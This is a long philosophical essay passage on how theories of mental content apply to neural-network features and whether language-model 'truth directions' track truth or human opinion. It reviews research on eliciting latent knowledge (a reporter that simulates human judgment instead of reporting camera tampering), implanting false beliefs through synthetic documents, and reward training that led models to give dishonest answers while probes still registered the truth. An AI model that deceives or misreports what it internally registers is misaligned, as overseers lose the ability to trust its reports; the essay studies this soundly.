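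If half the tomatoes are ripe and the disagreements are split evenly between ripe and unripe ones, the state shares $1-h(0.01)\approx 0.92$ bits with ripeness in training. On the second farm it shares only $1-h(0.4)\approx 0.03$ bits, although nothing in the network has changed.

### Channel conditions and relevant alternatives

Dretske treated any variation in the channel conditions as an irrelevant alternative when assessing what a signal indicates. For a measuring instrument, these conditions include an intact spring and leads of constant resistance, so Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives a broken spring a probability of zero. If every logical possibility counted, no instrument would carry any information, just as no refrigerator would be empty if dust and air molecules counted as things in it.

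An alternative can be relevant even if it rarely occurs. Suppose someone sees Jimmy at the door, and Jimmy has a twin, Johnny, who seldom comes home this early. On Dretske's account, the observer doesn't know that it is Jimmy if it could have been Johnny.

The tomato state carries the information that a tomato is ripe only if "tomatoes are red when and only when they are ripe" is a channel condition. This generalization fails for one training photograph in a hundred, so the exceptions look more like the case of Johnny than the case of the broken spring. On the second farm, it fails too often for anyone to take it for granted.

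Dretske conceded that deciding what is stable enough to be a channel condition involves an "arbitrary or pragmatic element", but replied that our concept of knowledge contains the same element. This is a fair defence of a theory of knowledge, since whether we say that someone knows something may well depend on which possibilities we take seriously, but it is weaker for a theory of content, which was supposed to explain what a state is about without relying on anyone's interests.

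Choosing a state's channel conditions also risks circularity, because we seem to need to know what the state represents before we can choose them. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, points out that recognising a tuba may require good light, whereas recognising stars requires darkness. Similarly, someone who thinks the tomato state means "ripe" will hold the variety of tomato fixed, while someone who thinks it means "red" will hold the colour of the lighting fixed.

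### The learning period

Dretske allowed for error by letting a limited learning period determine content. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, and corrects her until she can tell them apart. Her internal state develops as a response to the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an airplane and says "bird", the same state occurs without that information, and she has a false belief.

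The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections that Fodor made in 1984. The first is that nothing marks the end of learning. Children guess, make mistakes and use words correctly in the same week, and continue to do so for years. The second is that a mistake made after learning could also have happened during it. Suppose a student learns to recognise dogs, finishes her training and immediately mistakes a fox for a dog. If she had met the fox just before she finished, it would have activated the same state, so it is unclear why she learned "dog" rather than "dog or fox". One could answer that her teacher meant dogs, but this explains the content of her state by the content of the teacher's intention.

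Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, adds that organisms seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If a learning period must be a period of perfect indication, there may be no learning periods. He also notes that the proposal covers only learned representations, so it doesn't explain the content of innate ones. *Naturalizing Semantics* likewise argues that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't show that misrepresentation is possible.

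Fodor's question about the fox is especially hard for Dretske to dismiss, because Dretske uses a similar test himself. A child learning the concept of water sees only samples that contain oxygen, since all water does. Dretske argues that her state doesn't mean "oxygen" because she would not respond to rust or air, which also contain it. In his view, it matters which properties of the samples caused her response, and we can find this out by testing her on other substances. But then testing the first child on airplanes is equally legitimate. If she would have called them birds all along, perhaps she was responding to something that birds and airplanes share.

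The same test favours "red" as the content of the tomato state. A ripe yellow tomato doesn't activate the state and an unripe red one does, so redness caused the response during training. This would be true even if redness and ripeness had always occurred together in the training photographs.

Another version of the proposal counts only the things that actually caused someone to acquire a concept. Ryder attributes it to Jesse Prinz and illustrates it with two butterflies that look alike. If a person acquired a concept from Monarchs and never met a Viceroy, the concept is about Monarchs, and applying it to a Viceroy is a mistake. This answers Fodor's question about the fox by disregarding what a learner would have done. But it can't distinguish between properties that were present together. The tomatoes in the training photographs were mostly both ripe and red, and if the workers photographed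 them all in good light, "tomato in good light" fits the history too.

### Optimal conditions

Stampe proposed in 1977 that a state's content depends on what causes the state under good conditions, which he called fidelity conditions. For example, a tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean twelve years of growth, even though a tree may fail to add a ring in a terrible year. For a person looking at animals, fidelity conditions would presumably include good light and a short distance, and exclude fog that makes a fox look like a dog.

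According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor raised two difficulties for this approach as well. If only dogs activate a state in good light, its content might be either "dog" or "dog in good light". Even if the state means "dog" in good light, the theory has to explain why it keeps that meaning in fog, where both dogs and foxes activate it, rather than meaning "dog or fox" there.

The tomato state has both problems. On a farm where every tomato reddens exactly as it ripens, the state covaries perfectly with both ripeness and redness. We would call that farm optimal only if we already thought the state was about ripeness. If it is about redness, the second farm is just as good.

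*Covariance II* gives a more general reason why such conditions are hard to specify. A cat reliably activates a person's cat state only if she is paying attention and has the right background knowledge, and both involve representation. Similarly, a passage that describes the Golden Gate Bridge without naming it will activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature only if the network has already extracted a good deal about San Francisco from the words.

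Engineers call an input "in distribution" if it is statistically like the training data, a related notion that doesn't presuppose content. But Stampe needed conditions under which a state is a reliable guide to its object, and an input can be in distribution when those conditions don't hold. For example, a hoax about the bridge, a novel or an out-of-date news report may be typical of the training text.

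Appealing to a state's function doesn't remove the difficulty. In 1986, Dretske discussed the example of marine bacteria whose tiny internal magnets align them with the Earth's magnetic field. In the southern hemisphere, this makes them swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies. Its magnet may have misrepresented where the oxygen-free water was, or it may have correctly represented the direction of the field. According to Cummins, Dretske held that a state has the function of indicating something only if it would covary with that thing under optimal conditions. We therefore have to choose the conditions before we can decide what the function is. In *Naturalizing Content*, Paul Boghossian argues that an informational theory is unlikely to explain meaning in purely physical terms.

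### What a recorded training set settles

The circumstances that fix content seem easier to study in a trained network than in a child. The candidates are the network's pretraining data, its fine-tuning data, the inputs it receives in use, and every input it could have been given. Researchers can examine the first three directly if the developers have kept records, and they can test any input from the fourth.

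| Circumstances that count | Agreement with ripeness | Agreement with redness | Content suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training photographs | 99% | 100% | "Red", or "ripe" if the theory tolerates exceptions |
| Training photographs without the exceptions | 100% | 100% | A tie |
| Photographs from the second farm | 60% | 100% | "Red" |
| Every possible image | Unknown | Below 100% in any realistic network | Some complicated pattern of pixels |

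If the inputs at deployment fix a feature's content, that content can change when the network is moved. Suppose a theory lets a state represent any condition that it indicates with at least 95% reliability. The tomato state could then mean "ripe" on the first farm but not on the second. If the grower ran a copy on each farm, identical states in the two copies would differ in content. Some philosophers accept that the content of people's thoughts can depend on their surroundings in this way. But a chatbot may be helping one user with a novel and another with a tax return at the same moment, and it would be strange if its features differed in content between the two conversations.

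Counting every possible input avoids this but brings back the disjunction problem, because red plastic balls would activate the state. In a real network, some pixel patterns that don't look like anything would activate it too.

That leaves the training data, where the record helps with Fodor's objections. Training has a last step, so learning has a definite end. A researcher can also search the photographs for ripe yellow tomatoes, count them and check how the network responded to them at each saved stage. She can add more of them and train the network again, but she can't repeat a child's learning with extra examples.

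Retraining also exposes an ambiguity in the fox example between what a learner would have responded to and what training would have reinforced. If the student had met a fox during her lessons, it would have activated her dog state, but her teacher would then have corrected her. Similarly, about 1,000 of the 100,000 tomato photographs are exceptions, where the workers' labels favour ripeness over redness. These labels push the network toward detecting ripeness, but too weakly or too rarely to produce a better detector. The state therefore means "ripe" if its content is fixed by what training corrects toward, and "red" if it is fixed by what the state responds to. The training record supports both answers, so it can't settle which is correct.

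Searching the training data also can't separate two properties that always occur together. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method that finds concepts in a language model by comparing pairs of texts that differ in some respect. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't recover either one separately. Where the properties do sometimes occur separately, a researcher will find those cases only if she thinks to look for them and the data record what she needs. An unlabelled photograph of a tomato, for example, doesn't record how it tastes.

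### Shortcuts

In machine learning, a shortcut is a property that a network relies on because it predicts the right answer in training, although it predicts it poorly elsewhere. Redness, for example, is a shortcut for judging ripeness. In a 2019 experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a standard network trained on ordinary photographs chose it 22% of the time. The team then trained the same kind of network on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. This network chose the shape 81% of the time.

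Ordinary photographs rarely separate shape from texture, so the altered pictures served the same purpose as rust and air in Dretske's test. They showed which of the two properties had been causing the networks' answers. Retraining then showed that this depended largely on the data, because the network's design was the same in both cases. But Geirhos and colleagues measured only the networks' answers. A network that calls the picture an elephant may contain a state that falsely represents an elephant, or one that correctly represents wrinkled grey skin and that later layers use as a sign of elephants. To tell which, a researcher would have to find the state and test how later layers use it in other tasks.

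Researchers who interpret language models face similar problems. Joshi and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which a circuit, a group of components that seemed to produce some behaviour, proved brittle when the inputs changed. They also cite cases where a probe predicts a property accurately but steering along the same direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour. A description of a feature may also hold only for the range of texts researchers tested it on. The tomato state, for example, would pass as a ripeness detector in 99% of tests on the first farm.

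### When features form

A theory that appeals to a learning period must also say how long that period lasts for a given feature. It could be the whole of training or only the part in which the feature took shape. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, give some evidence of how much these two periods can differ. They studied two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at seven points from the start of training to the final step, 143,000. At each point they trained separate sparse autoencoders on four layers, then matched features between successive points by how similarly they responded to 20,000 positions in a sample of text.

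The study found 51 persistent features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one, counting a feature as persistent if it stayed stable across at least four of the six points after the start. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 37 of the smaller model's persistent features and 29 of the larger model's already existed. At that stage the smaller model was still bad at predicting text, with an error above 5 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with about 2.9 at the end. Around a third of the persistent features were weakly active before training had changed any weights. Training seems to have strengthened responses that random weights had produced by chance, so even the origin of these features does not fall wholly within a learning period.

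The inputs that activated these features settled early, but the features' directions, which affect how later layers process them, did not. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the persistent features' directions in the finished models with those from step 1,000, prediction error rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than when the features were removed altogether (0.90 and 0.52 nats). Most of these features may have acquired their content in the first 1% of training if content depends only on what a state responds to, but they acquired it much later if content also depends on use.

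Two details of the method limit this conclusion. The team accepted a match only if the two response patterns had a correlation of at least 0.5, so a feature whose responses changed a great deal would count as one feature disappearing and another appearing. Some of the stability therefore comes from the matching rule. The team also excluded any feature that responded to fewer than 0.5% of the sampled positions, which would rule out one as specialised as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Among the included features, those with broad responses at step 1,000 were far more likely to last. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. Features for particular things may well form later and change more.

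### A feature whose role changes

Fine-tuning can change how a network uses a feature without changing what activates it. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analyse how this happens when a network learns one task after another. They describe a feature by its vector $\phi$, and the part of the network that reads it by another vector $w$. The product

$$\gamma = w^\top \phi$$

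measures how strongly the reader relies on the feature. Suppose $\phi=(1,0)$ and $w=(2,0)$, so that $\gamma=2$. If new training rotates the feature to $(0,1)$ and leaves the reader alone, $\gamma$ falls to 0. The feature may still be active on exactly the same inputs, but this reader no longer responds to it. Changing the reader to $(0,2)$ restores the original effect. Masip and colleagues call the mismatch readout misalignment, and distinguish it from a loss of capacity, in which a feature fades or overlaps with others and later layers can't fully recover it.

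The rotated feature keeps its content on the view that content is carried information, but on a view that requires use, it loses its content for that task until the reader is corrected. This loss is acceptable if content is meant to explain what a network does, since a state that nothing reads explains none of the network's behaviour.

A feature that acquires a new use is a harder case. Suppose the grower fine-tunes her network to distinguish two tomato varieties, one red when ripe and the other yellow, using only photographs of ripe tomatoes. Training changes the later layers but not the redness state. That state now helps because redness indicates the variety. It can't help by indicating ripeness, because all the tomatoes are ripe.

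If the original training permanently fixed the content as "ripe", the state is still about ripeness, even though its new job has nothing to do with ripeness. If fine-tuning can give a state a new function, the content has changed from "ripe" to something like "the red variety". If content depends on what the state responds to, the content was "red" before fine-tuning and still is. I think this last account is the best of the three because it explains why the same state was useful for both tasks. It also handles a network that keeps its old output and gains the new one. For such a network, the other two accounts would either leave out one of the jobs or give the state two contents at once.

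The same reasoning applies to a language model fine-tuned to refuse dangerous requests. The model might have a feature that responds to descriptions of bombs and that helped it predict words such as "fuse" during pretraining. After fine-tuning, the feature may also make a refusal more probable. But if it is just as active when the model reads a history of the Blitz, "bombs" describes its content better than "request to refuse".

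The tomato state can still be wrong if we take its content to be "red". If the grower installed orange lamps in her sorting shed, a yellow tomato might look red in the photograph and activate the state. She could then say that the state had misrepresented the tomato, but someone who thought the state represented only the colours in the photograph would disagree.

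## Whether a truth feature tracks truth or what people would say

Researchers have found directions in language models' activations that separate true statements from false ones, and many call such a direction a truth feature. A feature that responded to whatever people would say is true would look almost the same, because people mostly write what they believe and are mostly right about everyday matters. Truth and what people say therefore go together in human writing, much as ripeness and redness did on the grower's first farm.

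Suppose a researcher tests two perfect detectors, one of truth and one of human opinion, on 1,000 statements, and people are right about 950 of them.

| Detector | Score against the facts | Score against people's answers | Right answers on the 50 statements people get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 95% | 50 |
| Human opinion | 95% | 100% | 0 |

A score of 95% therefore doesn't show that a feature tracks truth. A truth detector that made random errors on 5% of statements would get the same score as an opinion detector. We can distinguish them by looking at the 50 statements that people get wrong. The truth detector would get 47 or 48 of them right, and the opinion detector would get none right.

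The researcher also needs the correct answers to those 50. If she takes her labels from people, the opinion detector scores 100% and looks like the better detector of truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) warns of a similar bias, in which a probe captures a signal that reflects the researchers' labels rather than what the model represents.

Popular misconceptions are one source of such statements. *HalluLens* (2025) describes TruthfulQA, a 2022 test with 817 questions, most of them about false beliefs that many people hold. In the original results, larger models tended to be less truthful, as one might expect of systems that imitate human writing. But specialists have corrected most of these misconceptions in print, so a feature that classifies them correctly could be tracking what experts say. Distinguishing that from tracking truth would require statements on which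 experts are wrong or silent.

### The translator and the simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, posed the problem with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any given series of actions, and people choose a plan by judging the forecast video. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. A predictor that correctly forecasts the picture from a tampered camera must have registered the tampering somehow. The task is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal states.

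Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator translates the predictor's own states about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. People can label only the scenes they understand, and on those scenes the two reporters give the same answers. Training therefore favours neither reporter unless people make mistakes in labelling, in which case it favours the simulator, because the simulator copies those mistakes. Fine-tuning on human ratings likewise favours states that match the raters' beliefs.

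ARC, the research centre that published the report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Training on text adds a further problem. The predictor in the diamond example forecasts video, so it needs states about the diamond but not about anyone's opinion of it. A text-trained model has to track what writers believe, so a reporter might find a state that already represents those beliefs.

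*Two challenges for elk*, a response to the report, points out that a system's beliefs are hard to distinguish from its other representations. A novelist represents what her villain thinks without believing it, and a language model that continues the novel may do something similar.

### Early truth probes

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth feature without using anyone's labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers yes ($x^+$) and one that answers no ($x^-$). They then trained a probe $p$ on the model's activations to minimise the average of

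$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term is a consistency condition, since the statements' probabilities should add up to 1 if exactly one of them is true. The second term prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. No human judgment appears in the formula, so the method seemed to offer a way to avoid the human simulator.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that minimizing the loss in contrast-consistent search does not guarantee that a probe tracks truth. Let $h$ be 1 if a character in the prompt would answer yes to the question and 0 if the character would answer no. A probe that assigns $p(x^+)=h$ to the question answered yes and $p(x^-)=1-h$ to the question answered no makes both terms of the loss exactly zero, whether or not the character is right. In their experiments, training could produce a probe that tracked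 a character's opinion. The consistency condition cannot distinguish truth from the answers of anyone who never says both yes and no to the same question.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann also objected to probes trained with labels. They tested classifiers that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on true and false statements. The classifiers failed on negated versions of those statements, which means they were tracking something other than truth.

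Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that this failure depends on the layer probed. They trained probes at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on negated statements. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In layers 4 to 10 the probes scored close to 0, so they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled negation well. Some of the early failures may therefore have come from reading a layer in which the model had not yet combined the fact with the "not".

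Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used negation to separate truth from likely text. "Paris is not in France" is false, but "Paris" and "France" often occur together, so a model may assign it a higher probability than the true statement "Paris is not in Australia". They found that probes trained on true and false statements worked better on such datasets than probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text. This is good evidence that the feature doesn't just measure how probable a string is. The feature could still track what people would say, because anyone asked would agree that Paris is not in Australia.

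### Why predicting text might produce a truth feature

A model trained only to predict text has a use for a truth feature if true statements tend to occur near other true statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, tested this idea in an artificial world. Each training example had two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that registers whether the first attribute is correct can predict the second one better. When there are many possible attributes, it saves

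$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per example, which is 1 bit when half the examples are correct, 0.72 when 80% are, and 0.08 when 99% are. The small networks in the study first memorised which attribute belonged to which subject. Later in training, they developed a direction that separated true examples from false ones.

In this experiment, however, the "correct" attribute is just the one that most often follows the subject in the data. If the data had usually paired France with Rome, the same direction would have marked "France, Rome" as true. The experiment shows how a truth feature can form without any connection to the facts.

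Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for such clustering in news articles. Annotators had marked about 2% of the events mentioned as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that says "the strike did not take place" contains an event marked false but may be accurate, so the result is only weak evidence that false *assertions* cluster.

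Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, examined what happens when the training text contradicts itself. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how much of the probability went to the correct solution:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

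where the sum covers every wrong solution that his program could have generated. A model that just reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, which is no preference at all. One other false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation, did lose out slightly, so consistency isn't the whole explanation.

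Popular misconceptions are consistent errors, since people who believe one tend to make the same mistake. If large models behave like these small ones, predicting text will lead them to favour the truth over scattered mistakes, but not over a misconception that people repeat as often as others correct it.

### How far truth probes generalise

A feature that tracked truth in general should work for geography, arithmetic and logic. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes mostly fail to transfer from one task to another, though probes do transfer between tasks that involve recalling facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), by contrast, reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were better at judging answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many subjects, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

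In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reconcile such findings by proposing that a model has some truth directions that work for almost every subject and others that work for only one. They tested five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), and probes trained on any one kind also worked well on the others.

The success with fiction supports the opinion reading. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only in the sense that Tolkien wrote it. If a probe trained on facts like the boiling point of water also classifies the statement about Frodo as true, the direction it has found responds to what it is correct to say about a subject, whether the world or a book makes it correct. The model may still have a narrower feature for facts about the world, since Ying and colleagues found directions that work for one kind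 of truth and not for the rest.

The probes failed almost completely in two other cases, scoring about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked for statements by a dishonest person, and the team counted true statements as lies because they broke that expectation. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 and one that tracked the expectation would score near 1, so the probes tracked neither reliably. A probe trained on all the cases did well on all of them.

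Role-play allows a more direct test of whether a feature follows somebody's opinion. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told three models to adopt personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They placed true and false answers under the same persona's instructions and applied eight earlier probes. Several scored below 0.5 on Llama 3.3 70B. To find out what the probes were tracking, the team built datasets in which truth conflicted with one rival property at a time.

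- In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer the more probable one.
- In the persona-belief test, the prompt described someone who privately believed something false, for example that $7\times 6=13$.
- In the compliance test, the model was supposed to answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer did so: "[11]" against "(13)" for $7+6$.

Every earlier probe failed at least one test, and nearly all did worse than chance on compliance. The team then trained a new probe on data that included cases where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. It scored 1.0 on all three tests, which is unsurprising because the team designed its training data to separate these properties. Its score of 0.976 on the shared-persona answers is better evidence, since its training data contained no personas.

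This convincingly answers the worry about a character's opinion, but it leaves the general question open. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded any question on which the ordinary assistant disagreed with the accepted answer, so none of their test items is like the 50 statements in the example. Their probe would have scored the same whether it tracked truth or what a well-informed person would say.

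Falsehoods that people once believed come closer to those 50. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared false claims that a historical figure would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous ether transmits light, with false claims on the same topics that he would have rejected. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 to speak as the figure made it play the part convincingly, but raised the truth feature's reading on the believed falsehoods by only 0.05. A model's statements in character can therefore change a great deal with little change in the feature.

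Even so, the believed falsehoods ended up at 0.43, so they must have been at about 0.38 before the fine-tuning, well above the average for false statements. The feature may have been responding to centuries of books that assert them, or claims about the ether may be harder to classify than the simple statements used to set the scale. Comparing the readings for both kinds of falsehood in the unmodified model would help to decide between these explanations, because people asserted only one kind.

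### Planted falsehoods

Researchers can also separate truth from what people would say by training a model on false text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, chose false claims, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each claim, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbooks, as if it were true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. This changed the model's training text without changing whether the claims were true.

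The truth feature mostly tracked the text. Probes trained on general knowledge usually classified the planted claim as true and the original fact as false, except when the claim was absurd. The models also used the planted claims in other tasks, and usually defended the claims when another model disputed them.

The feature may have the content "this is true" and misrepresent the planted claim, rather than being about what people say. Similarly, a person who read 40,000 articles about baking cakes at 450°F would probably come to believe them, and her false belief would be about cakes, not articles. The experiment shows what the feature covaries with when the text differs from the truth, but we still need a theory of content to determine whether the feature represents what it covaries with.

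The results depended heavily on how plausible the planted claim was. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage. Slocum and colleagues also planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained stricter probes to find any direction that separated the true from the false. These probes still picked out most of the planted false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events.

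The team suggests that the stricter probe may have succeeded by detecting that the planted documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. This explanation is more cautious than concluding that the model still registers the truth. In addition, a great deal of other text contradicts an inverse cube law, while almost none contradicts a plausible report about a recent event. The pattern of successes is what one would expect from a feature that measures how well a claim fits with everything else people have written, because such a feature has no basis for rejecting a false claim that other text doesn't contradict.

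A prompt may also be able to make a model accept a false fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a single round of fine-tuning that teaches a model to accept whatever facts its prompt marks as given. In some evaluations this worked nearly as well as training on documents for each fact, but in others it worked less well. It improved as the fine-tuning included more facts. If truth features also followed such prompts, the 40,000 documents would be unnecessary.

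### Standards for belief

One might ask what would make a model's state a belief at all before asking whether that belief is about the world. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

- **Accuracy:** the state should mostly be right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
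- **Coherence:** its verdicts should fit together, so that it doesn't accept both a statement and its negation.
- **Uniformity:** the same kind of state should mark truth across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it in working out what to say.

Herrmann and Levinstein also answer the argument that a system trained to predict text can't be tracking truth. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for having true beliefs, but tracking the truth often helped them survive. Tracking the truth might likewise help a system predict text.

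A detector of human opinion could meet the standard of accuracy, since it is right 95% of the time in the example. It could also be uniform, and a model could use it. Coherence is a more promising way to tell truth from opinion, because a group's majority opinions can conflict even when each member is consistent. Suppose one person accepts both $P$ and $Q$, another accepts only $P$, and a third accepts only $Q$. Most accept $P$ and most accept $Q$, but most reject "$P$ and $Q$". A state that followed the majority on all three statements would be incoherent, so a coherent state has to depart from the majority on at least one. Researchers could look for such cases in surveys and check whether a truth feature departs from the majority in the right place. This test would not rule out that the feature tracks the opinion of a single consistent expert.

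Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along several truth directions and measured the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones. Directions specific to one subject raised it by 0.05 on average, while the most general directions lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, but they suggest that the direction that best separates true from false across subjects may not be one the model relies on when it answers factual questions.

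*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) proposes that truth probes measure a model's own judgment about what is true. It reports that this signal predicts whether the model will take back an answer, which is some evidence that the model uses the signal. If the proposal is right, a truth probe that works correctly can still misclassify a statement because the model is wrong about it.

### Training on checked answers

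Reinforcement learning can also reward a model when a program accepts its answer. How far this removes human opinion depends on how the program checks the answer. If it compares the answer with an answer key, the reward still depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the key. Running the model's code on a set of tests avoids this, but code can pass every test and still be wrong. A program that checks each step of a formal proof comes closest to rewarding truth, since nobody's opinion of the theorem affects the result. People still choose the axioms and decide whether the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind.

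Models that reason at length before they answer seem to encode whether their answers are correct. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the intermediate answers in a model's reasoning were correct. The best probes scored above 0.9 on competition mathematics. Probes did much worse on a similar model that had not learned to reason at length. Stopping the reasoning as soon as a probe was confident used 24% fewer tokens without losing accuracy, so the models were not making full use of this information.

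Most of these models had learned from text written by DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, rather than directly from a checker. Their correctness signal was also fairly narrow. For one model, a probe trained on school arithmetic problems scored 0.80 on harder mathematics but only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

Training with a checker may also work mainly with what a model has already learned from text. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when given many attempts. On one mathematics test, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The states that help such models find a proof may have formed while the model was predicting human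 writing, and survived because the checker rewarded their results. Which of these histories matters for the states' content depends on how long the learning period lasts.

An artificial logic task most clearly separates a fact from what anyone has said about it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, gave a 3-billion-parameter model sets of facts and rules and asked whether a particular conclusion followed. A program generated the problems at random, so no person had ever stated the answers. Training rewarded the model for claiming that a conclusion followed, even if it gave no valid proof. In some runs this reward was too large, and the model learned to claim that nearly every conclusion followed.

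A probe that Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted before this training could still tell the cases apart, scoring between 0.92 and 0.99 in ten models that had stopped giving honest answers. The internal difference between the cases therefore survived, and the probe's readings still ranked them by whether the conclusion followed. But the readings as a whole had shifted towards the answers the models had learned to give. With its original cutoff, the probe now classified 55% to 98% of the conclusions that didn't follow as ones that did, in agreement with the models' false answers.

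This result shows that such a state can do more than repeat what people *have* said. It is harder to rule out that the state tracks what people *would* say, because a careful person who worked through the rules would also reach the right answer.

When a model finds a proof that no person had found, it can't be repeating one from its training text. But this doesn't by itself show that a truth feature tracks truth rather than opinion. Mathematicians often believe a conjecture long before anyone proves it, so a feature that tracked their opinion would already have classified it as true. A counterexample to a conjecture that most mathematicians believed is better evidence, because truth and opinion differ there.

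Mathematicians would accept the counterexample once they had checked it, as defenders of the opinion reading could point out, but only because it is correct. If "what people would say" means what they would say after checking every step without error, then in mathematics the opinion reading no longer differs from the truth reading. It remains an alternative only if it refers to what people actually believe or would say without such checking, and a new counterexample is evidence against that version. The evidence would be stronger if researchers also found a state in the model that marked the conjecture as false and helped to produce the counterexample. A correct proof doesn't by itself show that the model has a truth feature, since many separate tricks for choosing the next step could also have produced it.

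Mathematics is also an awkward subject for causal theories. Dretske required that a fact have a probability below 1 before the signal arrives, but a theorem has a probability of 1 from the start, so strictly no state can carry the information that it is true. Fodor's theory depends on what would happen if the link from the truth were broken, and it is hard to say what the world would be like if a theorem were false. One can avoid both problems by considering sentences instead. A sentence picked at random may or may not express a theorem, and one can ask whether a state responds to those that do. The state's content is then a property of sentences, much as "this passage concerns the Golden Gate Bridge" is a property of passages.

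### What the theories predict

The theories of content disagree about what these results mean. The table applies them to a truth feature that meets the ordinary tests.

| Theory | After training on text alone | After training on checked proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Content is whatever the state shares most information with | What people say, by the data-processing inequality | Whichever of truth and opinion the feature agrees with more closely |
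| Asymmetric dependence | What people say, since the feature follows planted documents | Truth, if the feature would still respond to it when people's statements changed |
| Content requires use | None, unless later layers rely on the feature | The same |
| Content depends on what made the state persist | What writers assert | What the checker accepts, which for a sound proof checker is also true |
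| Content is an explanatory gloss | Either label, depending on the question | Either label |

To test whether a feature tracks truth or what people would say, a researcher needs problems that a program can solve and people can't, along with a tempting shortcut that sometimes gives the wrong answer. Large versions of the logic problems would work if most people guessed that a conclusion follows whenever it shares many terms with the facts. The researcher could fit a probe on problems where the shortcut gives the correct answer, then apply it unchanged to problems where it doesn't. She would do this for one copy of the model trained on documents that recommend the shortcut and another rewarded by a program that derives the answer. She would also change the feature by hand in each copy to see whether the model's answers changed.

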